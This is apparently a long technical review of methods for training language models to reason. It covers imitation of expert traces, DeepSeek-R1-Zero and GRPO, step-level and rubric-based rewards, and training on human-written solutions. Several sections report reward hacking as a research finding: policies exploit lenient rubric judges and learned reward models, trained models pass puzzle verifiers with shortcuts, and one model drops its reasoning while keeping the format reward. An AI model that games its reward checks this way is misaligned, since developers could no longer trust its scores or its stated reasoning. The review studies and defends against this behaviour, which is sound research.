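Similarly, an expert's action doesn't fully reveal the reasoning behind it. LeAct's filter keeps an explanation if it makes the expert's action more likely, and several explanations can do that. Because published case reports favour unusual diseases, the explanation "this is a published case, so the obvious diagnosis is probably wrong" would make a diagnosis of Still's disease more likely than one of spotted fever. An explanation based on the timing of the rash would do the same. Both could pass the filter, but only the second would help with an ordinary patient.

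Yang and colleagues tested for one such shortcut by comparing explanations that quoted the solver's exact probabilities with those that didn't. The ones without the numbers had higher average scores. The results on unseen card ranks are further evidence that the model learned something about poker that it could use elsewhere. Tests of this kind can expose a shortcut that fails in new situations, but they can't establish that a trace matches the expert's thinking. In poker there is no such thinking to match. The solver finds its strategy by playing against itself many times and adjusting its probabilities, so LeAct's verbal reasons are new.

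RARO gives even less assurance about the reasoning, because its critic's input doesn't include the reasoning traces. A trace full of errors gets the same reward as a sound one if it leads to the same answer. Fanconi and colleagues' method does evaluate the traces, but it needs expert traces to learn from, and most experts don't leave any.

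## The case for scoring answers against checks and rubrics

An expert's records can contain mistakes and may not reveal the expert's goal. Developers avoid both problems when they can define success, because they can then reward it and let the model work out how to achieve it. For the Still's disease patient, they would reward any answer that matches the confirmed diagnosis. Nobody has to record a doctor's reasoning, and the model can become better at diagnosis than the doctor.

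Scoring answers against a check assumes that the check captures what matters, that some of the model's attempts succeed, and that how the model reaches the answer doesn't matter. Developers can replace the check with a rubric when no single answer is right.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Training on automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its best-known demonstration is DeepSeek's R1-Zero model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that imitating human reasoning limits a model to the level of its examples and keeps it from finding better, non-human ways to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, adds that the answers people write often leave out reflection and verification, which a model needs to learn.

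The team therefore took DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. The model had to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A program checked mathematics answers against known solutions and ran code on test cases. Correct answers earned an accuracy reward, and using the markers correctly earned a format reward of equal weight. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

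During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%, far above the average score of human competitors. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and the model began to check its own steps and try alternatives. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

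R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason well without training on human examples after pretraining. But it still drew on human reasoning, because its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code. The data also included some web pages of answers by OpenAI's models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this material enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

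The experiment is weaker evidence that human examples hold a model back. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1, in stages. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Following explicit instructions (IF-Eval) | Win rate on a preference benchmark (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
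|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with checks only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on human-like reasoning | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general tasks | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with checks and reward models | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

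The comparison closest to DeepSeek's hypothesis is between R1-Zero and Dev2, which was trained on human-like examples before reinforcement learning and scored four points lower on AIME. But Dev2 was also rewarded for keeping to one language, and Guo and colleagues found that this reward slightly reduced performance. The finished R1 scored a little higher than R1-Zero, so any harm from the examples did not last.

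### Group Relative Policy Optimization

R1-Zero learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO doesn't need that model. It samples $G$ outputs for a question, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives output $i$ the advantage

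$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Still's disease case and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one attempt were right, it would get +2.65 and the others −0.38, so each success has a stronger effect when successes are rare.

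Training then raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest. For one output $o_i$ to question $q$, the quantity to increase is

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the output's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a right answer has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further does not increase the training objective. This keeps one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. GRPO usually also includes a KL penalty.

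Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if the model misreads a blood test but still succeeds, training reinforces the misreading too. Over many attempts, misreadings should appear more often in failures than in successes, so the error can average out, but only if it makes the model fail more often.

### Problems the model never solves

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 25% chance of success per attempt fails all eight about 10% of the time, but with a 1% chance it does so 92% of the time. The hardest problems can therefore provide the least signal, even though the model most needs to learn from them.

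The waste can be large. On a set of hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% with 16 attempts at each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between a checkpoint's share of completely unsolved problems and its performance. This doesn't show how much harm the missing signal does, because a weaker model would leave more problems unsolved anyway.

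One remedy is to make hard problems easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the opening of a reference solution and adjusts the length of that opening to control how often the model succeeds. The total push toward right answers is greatest when half the attempts succeed. In a group of eight attempts, four right answers have an advantage of 1 each, for a total of 4, while two right answers have a total of about 3.5. This remedy brings back the need for worked solutions, although the model still has to finish them itself.

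Developers can also divide attempts among questions more carefully. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) criticises giving every question the same number of attempts, because easy questions get more than they need and hard ones get too few to produce a success.

A third possibility is to learn from the failures. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that failed attempts preceding a first success show more early uncertainty than dead ends do. Its method uses this difference to penalise some failed attempts more than others, so even a group with no correct answer provides a training signal. Compared with GRPO, it raised pass@256 by 10.0 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025, which suggests the model found solutions it had almost never reached before.

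### Scoring steps instead of answers

Scoring each step of the reasoning also gives more signal. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared this with scoring only the final answer, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong.

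People then read the reasoning behind correct answers. Among models trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, without first imitating human solutions, the best made at least one wrong step in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer. The best method with feedback on steps did so in 3.8%. These figures are uncertain. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if only errors that both readers reported were counted, and rise to 22.8% if errors that either reader reported were counted.

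Training a model to reason well didn't always require labels for each step. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict from each partial solution whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps better than they matched the final outcomes it had trained on. Among solutions with the right final answer, reinforcement learning against this reward model cut the share containing a wrong step to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to GSM8K.

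*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment at OpenAI, which found that feedback on steps produces more reliable reward models. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. A reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of those probabilities, so ten steps at 98% each would score 82%. When the highest-scoring solution was chosen from many written by a GPT-4 model, it was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems.

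On more than 200 newer exam questions, selecting solutions with this reward model gave 72.9% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues used these reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training a model against a reward model gives it far more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

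At DeepSeek, Guo and colleagues chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether to score steps or outcomes, because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Fanconi and colleagues had similar problems when they tried to reward every token.

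In 2026, researchers were still using step-level rewards, and many were trying to make them easier to obtain or harder to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) uses the check on the final answer to control when step scores count. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks whether each step satisfies a formal specification. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the need for step labels. A model judges each step of a solution, then predicts whether the solution is correct, and is rewarded only for the prediction. The method relies on the step judgements becoming more accurate during training, because accurate judgements help the model predict correctly.

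Step scores can still outperform outcome scores in long tasks. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), data-analysis agents whose rewards included step scores reached 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, beating agents with outcome rewards alone. After 200 training steps, the outcome-only agent's choices had become much less varied and its reward had stopped rising, while the agent with step scores kept improving.

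### Rubrics for work with several good answers

A check needs an answer to compare with, but a patient's question about treatment may have many good answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each question its own rubric. Each criterion is a statement that a judge model can mark true or false. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer satisfies criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

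$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A rubric with only one criterion, "the final answer is correct", makes this the same as RLVR.

Language models wrote most of the rubrics, using a reference answer in place of an expert's guidance. The models labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. The main datasets contain about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

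One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends starting with only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly can cause harm. The rubric has seven criteria:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
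| Recommends about 150 units | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit as a reason for caution | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

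An answer that uses the patient's details, works through the formula and recommends all 780 units meets the first and fifth criteria, so it earns $1.7/5.3 = 0.32$. An answer that meets every criterion except the optional one earns 0.94. A lenient judge might also credit the first answer, which is dangerous, for showing its calculation, even though it never notes the safer dose. That would raise its reward to 0.45.

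Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, although a weighted sum is easier to inspect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Scoring with rubrics produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over scoring by a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer.

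A further experiment, with training and test questions both from HealthBench, separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a single score | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a single score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a language model, without reference answers | 32.0% |
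| Rubrics by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a language model, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over a single unaided score. Turning that reference into a rubric adds another four points. Rubrics written by a language model with a good answer to work from were about as useful as rubrics written by people, which would make the method much cheaper. But applying the same general criteria, such as conciseness and correct information, to every question worked poorly.

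Rubrics can also supplement checks. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one project used checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions, and the combination worked better than either alone. Another used rubrics to penalise bad steps in mathematical solutions that a check on the final answer would accept.

### Answers that pass without being good

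Gunjal and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge in both training and their HealthBench evaluation. A policy that learned to exploit this judge's mistakes would therefore also score well in the evaluation. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't have this problem, because that test has fixed answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much exploitation occurs. They trained models on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers. Judged by the panel's majority vote, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria before the models were trained.

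Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share, by weight, of the criteria on which answers newly earned credit during training were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Some of the rise may have occurred because fewer genuine improvements were left to credit. But the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

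The most common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example. Judges also credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The two judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other.

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. The panel members compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall.

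Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics was for content, disclaimers or formatting that an answer should contain, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. It's easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead. After training, the model met more of the criteria for including something and slightly fewer of those for correctness or omission, while its answers became longer and contained more false claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy a criterion about consulting a doctor by adding a stock disclaimer.

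These judges are models too, and they may share a dislike of long answers that patients and doctors don't have. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model in each setting. Still, their result affects how to read HealthBench scores, because about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards including things. A model can therefore score higher while its answers get worse overall.

Adding more criteria about what to avoid helps only if those criteria are good. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria that a language model had written, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that anticipating a model's most serious mistakes takes human expertise.

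*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the rubric harder to exploit by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) test such defences by giving a judge known biases and watching for when a policy begins to exploit them, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

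Developers can also stop training before exploitation does much damage. Mahmoud and colleagues compare the probability a model assigns to its own rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap should shrink as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main experiments, the gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, and under the weaker judge it gave developers no way to tell that quality had peaked.

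Models can also exploit programs that check answers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles that required a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR instead listed the correct label for each train, which passed the check. Helff and colleagues can expose this shortcut by testing the answer on another puzzle with the same logical structure, because a true rule still works there but a list of particular trains does not. Better checks can remove a shortcut once someone has found it. Until then, training reinforces it, and the habit might affect how the model behaves elsewhere.

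DeepSeek limited this risk by using checks wherever it could. R1's last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and only the final 400 included rewards from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. Guo and colleagues found that more steps with the preference reward could lead the model to exploit it. They concede that scaling up this kind of training remains an open problem for tasks like writing, where reliable rewards are hard to build.

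### Whether the route to the answer matters

A reward for the final answer preserves a model's written reasoning only if the reasoning helps the model get the reward. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) provide an example in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They gave models a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, and asked which idea would score better on a particular benchmark. Published results supplied the answers for 11,488 pairs. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea when the pair was shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

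In one run, Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, without first showing it any examples of reasoning. The model earned 3 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, with smaller rewards for using the required formatting markers. Partway through training, it stopped writing out its reasoning but still received the formatting reward. Its accuracy rose from 25.3% before training to 72.7%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. When the researchers penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences before answering.

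Training worked better when the model was first fine-tuned on a small set of reasoning traces, drawn from papers that explained why one method had beaten another. After training with DAPO, this model wrote coherent reasoning and reached 71.4%. A model given the same fine-tuning but trained with another variant of GRPO also reached 71.4%, but its reasoning shrank to superficial claims, for example that one idea was more recent when neither had a date.

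Coherent reasoning did not consistently improve forecasts on new material either. On pairs from fields outside language processing, the model with coherent reasoning scored 48.4% and the model without reasoning scored 46.0%. On a test set another team built, the model with coherent reasoning scored 61.8% and the one without reasoning scored 65.9%. The model with superficial justifications scored highest on both sets.

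The difference between the tasks probably explains why R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer under a similar reward. A competition mathematics problem requires intermediate results that a model can't easily compute without writing them down. Predicting which research idea will win may depend more on recognising patterns, which a model can learn to do without explaining them. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning on only the winners, with no reasoning, scored highest on the main test, at 77.1%.

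Supporters of outcome rewards can reply that the method should lead a model to drop unhelpful reasoning. If somebody only wants a forecast, this saves time and computation. The user can judge the model by its record, as they might judge a weather forecaster.

That reply is weaker when people need the reasoning itself. A researcher choosing between two ideas may want to know why one is better, and a pupil needs correct steps as well as a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues point out that wrong answers are easy to filter out when a check exists, but correct answers with wrong reasoning are not. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis faces the same difficulty.

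Developers can instead reward the reasoning as well as the answer. *FaithMed* (2026) scores each step of a medical answer on relevant criteria, such as whether the model looked for evidence and how it appraised what it found. DeepSeek used a simpler reward for keeping to one language, accepting a slight loss in performance to make the reasoning more readable. But a model rewarded for its reasoning can raise its score with steps that look good to the judge, whether or not they led to its answer.

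## Can models learn from reasoning as people write it?

Developers who pay for expert reasoning usually assume that correct human solutions are the best text to train on. Others think a model learns best from text close to what it would write itself, even if that text contains more mistakes. *Quiet-STaR* (2024), which trains models on reasoning they generate themselves, notes that human annotation is expensive, off-policy (unlike what the model would write), and limited by the annotators' ability, with no clear way to teach problems they can't solve.

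Supervised fine-tuning may work poorly on human-written reasoning because it pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. If a mathematician writes "whence" where the model would have written "so", training pushes up the probability of that word as hard as that of an equally improbable key step. Human solutions may contain many improbable word choices like this, and solutions by a similar model should contain fewer.

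### Human solutions and model-written ones

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on three kinds of worked solution: correct human solutions from the datasets, model-written solutions with right final answers, and model-written solutions with wrong ones. To produce the model-written solutions, a larger model, usually Gemma-2-27B-IT, attempted each training problem 64 times, and a program checked only the final answers. Chandra and colleagues then picked one right and one wrong attempt at random for each problem that had both.

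The datasets were MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MBPP (short Python programs). Each of the three training sets had 594 solutions for GSM8K and 354 for MBPP. For MATH, the sets had 7,500 human solutions, 5,809 model-written solutions with right answers and 6,076 with wrong answers, so the human set had the advantage of size. The table gives each model's best test score during training. The last two columns show results from training on solutions by Gemma-2-27B-IT.

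| Test and model | Untrained, four examples in the prompt | Human solutions | Model-written, wrong answers | Model-written, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | – | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40% | 43% | 49% |
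| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28% | 45% | 47% |

Llama-3.1-8B also reached 23% on MATH when it trained on right-answer solutions it had written itself.

The final answer was a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning before it. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. One solution counted the same case three times and reached the right answer, 9, by luck. Another split the problem into the correct cases but miscounted two of them and got 15. Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions by Gemma-2-27B-IT with right answers and ten with wrong answers. Four of those with right answers had fundamentally flawed reasoning, and six of those with wrong answers had only minor errors.

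The model-written text was also closer to what the student models would have written. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's loss was 0.86 on the human MATH solutions and 0.57 on the model-written solutions with right answers. These losses correspond to typical token probabilities of about 42% and 57%.

But among texts that are equally familiar to the model, sound reasoning still matters a great deal. Chandra and colleagues also had the larger model write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas. These solutions had a starting loss of 0.59, almost the same as the right-answer solutions, yet training on them alone cut Gemma-2-2B's score to 8%, below the 12% it got untrained and without examples. When flawed solutions made up a quarter of the training set, the score was 18%, about the same as with human solutions.

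Human solutions look weakest in comparison with the untrained models. On MATH, training on thousands of human solutions did no better than giving the untrained model four examples in its prompt. The results for Gemma-2-2B held up when Chandra and colleagues repeated the training five times, with average scores of 16.2% for human solutions, 18.3% for wrong answers and 22.3% for right answers.

Other results are less certain. Taking the best score during training favours runs whose scores fluctuate. Averaged over the whole run, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17% on MATH with human solutions and 15% with the wrong-answer ones, which reverses the order in the table. The MBPP training text was only code, so it provides little evidence about reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B already solved 53% of MATH without training and gained little from any kind of solution. All the students date from 2024 and have at most 9 billion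 parameters, and Chandra and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently. They also scored the students almost entirely on final answers and tests of code, so the students' own reasoning could contain the same errors as the training text without lowering their scores.

### Rewriting the human solutions

If unfamiliar wording is the problem, rewording the human solutions should help. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase them while keeping the same logical steps. With these paraphrases, Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH rose from 17% to 20%. Gemma-2-9B, the largest student in the study, rose from 30% to 37%, its best result. It reached 34% when trained on solutions with right answers that Gemma-2-27B-IT had written from scratch.

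The reason paraphrasing worked is less clear. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, which seems a small change for such a gain. The paraphrases may also have helped in other ways. In the paper's example, a problem about a random point in a square, the paraphrase includes the formula for a circle's area and ends with the "Final Answer" line that the test prompt requires, neither of which is in the human original.

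### Asking people to write down their thinking

Textbook solutions were never meant to record thought, so their failure is weak evidence about whether models can learn from writing that does record it. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, came closer to testing this. They asked former math competitors to solve 50 problems and document their thinking in great detail, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the results. For comparison, they trained the same model on 50 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family.

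The model trained on human text solved 5.5% of 256 competition problems per attempt, and the one trained on QwQ's traces solved 19.3%. When trained on 50 QwQ traces that ended in wrong answers, the model solved 21.2%. The untrained model solved 5.4% when its prompt included examples of QwQ's reasoning.

Du and colleagues revised the human text three times. They added headings such as "But wait...", then a section on simpler special cases, and finally put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. None of these versions beat the first. Having a model edit the last version raised the score from 4.5% to 10.0%, even though the edited text was less than half as long. Hesitant phrases don't seem to be what makes QwQ's traces effective, because deleting the ten most common ones barely lowered the score, to 18.7%.

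Du and colleagues suggest that the human text was harder to learn from because it mixed several writers' styles. They also observe that people usually solve a problem informally first and write the solution afterwards, often putting conclusions before the steps that support them. Think-aloud researchers would class such solutions as reports made after the event, and rearranging them can't restore ideas that the writers left out. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against training on reasoning reconstructed afterwards, at least in sets of 50 examples, but weak evidence against training on reasoning recorded as it happens.

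### Filling in the steps that experts skip

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) starts from the observation that expert solutions skip steps, because experts write for readers who can fill them in. A doctor might write that the timing of a rash makes spotted fever less likely without explaining why, and a mathematician might write "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" and give only the result. A model that copies such sentences learns to jump to conclusions that it can't reach reliably without the intermediate work.

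Their method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), has the model expand each solution in its own words before training on it:

1. A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, receives the problem and the expert's solution. Its instructions are to solve the problem as if for the first time, show every step and never mention the solution.
2. With an ordinary chat model, the teacher can write the whole expansion. Reasoning models tend to refer to the solution anyway, so for them the student, which can't see the solution, proposes each token. If the teacher gives that token a probability of at least 80%, it stays. Otherwise the teacher supplies a token.
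3. The student trains on the expansions with a loss that discourages unjustified jumps.

The last step is necessary because a model that has already seen the result may force its argument to fit. In one of the paper's examples, the expansion dropped the irrational part of a derived number to reach the known answer. Ordinary fine-tuning would train the student to reproduce such forced justifications along with the sound steps.

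Mendes and colleagues therefore create a second frozen copy that favours jumps. It sees only a list of numbers and expressions from the expert's solution, without the reasoning that connects them. At each token of an expansion, the loss is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{T}}\big) - \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{N}}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{\text{T}}$ is the teacher with the full solution and $\pi_{\text{N}}$ is the copy with only the list. The first term pulls the student toward the teacher, and the second pushes it away from the copy that jumps. The constant $\gamma$, which they set to 0.1, controls the strength of the push.

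Suppose the next token can either start a derivation or jump to the result. The teacher gives the derivation a 70% probability, and the copy with the list gives it 20%. Without the second term, the best student would match the teacher at 70%. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the student's best probability for each option is proportional to $(\pi_{\text{T}}/\pi_{\text{N}}^{\gamma})^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, so the derivation gets about 75%. The correction is small at each token, but a long solution has many such choices.

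### What DAIL gained

Mendes and colleagues collected two sets of human solutions. The first has solutions by members of an online mathematics community to 417 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve in 32 attempts. The second has 669 Olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Plain supervised fine-tuning on the AIME solutions made the model worse on new problems, although it did very well on the training problems. Giving the model only the final answers and letting it invent justifications also made it worse. Neither the expert's method nor the model's own style was enough alone. The next table compares DAIL with reinforcement learning by GRPO. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@128.

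| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IMO-AnswerBench | BeyondAIME | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8%, 33.5% | 4.1%, 41.0% | 9.8%, 51.7% |
| GRPO on the same 417 problems | 7.7%, 32.8% | 4.2%, 40.0% | 9.0%, 53.3% |
| GRPO on over 40,000 other problems | 7.7%, 27.8% | 4.9%, 27.0% | 12.0%, 41.7% |
| DAIL | 6.4%, 37.8% | 4.3%, 46.0% | 8.8%, 63.3% |

DAIL widened the range of problems the model could sometimes solve but did not make it more likely to solve a problem in one attempt. Pass@1, which measures this, fell slightly on two of the three tests. The wider range is still useful where a check can pick out the correct attempt. It might also help later reinforcement learning, which gets no signal from problems that the model never solves.

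Most of the improvement on BeyondAIME came from training the student to match the teacher, which raised pass@128 from 41.0% for the untrained model to 44.0%. Adding the second term of the loss, the penalty on forced justifications, raised it to 46.0%. BeyondAIME has 100 problems, so the penalty accounts for about two additional solved problems.

After training on Chen's proofs, Qwen3 reasoning models used half as many reasoning tokens to reach about the same pass@128 as the untrained models. Ordinary RLVR could not have used these proofs because there is no simple way to check their answers. But DAIL needs a capable student. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed at 24% pass@128 on BeyondAIME, and its pass@1 fell from 0.64% to 0.47%. When Qwen had 4,096 tokens to reason with, training on traces by a much larger model gave a pass@128 of 55%, compared with 49% for DAIL.

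Mendes and colleagues also tested whether training on mathematics affected performance in science, using the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond. For Qwen3 with 4,096 reasoning tokens, pass@1 went from 55.1% to 54.7% and pass@128 from 93.4% to 96.0%. A high pass@128 means little on this test, because someone who guesses at random among four options will include the right one 94% of the time in ten guesses. The rise in pass@128 is about five of the 198 questions and may only mean that the model's answers became more varied. With smaller token limits, pass@1 rose by less than one point. The results therefore show that DAIL did little harm to scientific reasoning, but they are poor evidence of an improvement.

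Mendes and colleagues also applied DAIL to HealthBench, giving the teacher both the expert answers and the grading rubrics. The student's total score on harder cases stayed at 0.16. So far, DAIL's clearest gains with expert solutions are in mathematics.

### Missing steps can be harmless

Other experiments suggest that gaps alone don't make a text hard to learn from. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) removed about 20% of the tokens from the middle of model-written traces. Training on these shortened traces raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average score on three tests from 73.5% to 75.2%, and two smaller Qwen3 models also improved by one to two points. Keeping only the start or only the end of each trace usually lowered scores.

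The middle of a model's trace often contains repeated checks and abandoned attempts, so the cuts may have removed little of value. An expert's solution is already short and may leave out what the student needs. Still, the detailed solutions in Du and colleagues' experiment also failed, so adding explanation isn't always enough.

### Models that stop reasoning

Training text can also leave out the reasoning trace. This is common when a company adapts a reasoning model to its own field, because its records usually contain only questions and responses. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) describes fine-tuning four reasoning models on chemistry questions. Each training response gave a short explanation and an answer, with no separate trace before them.

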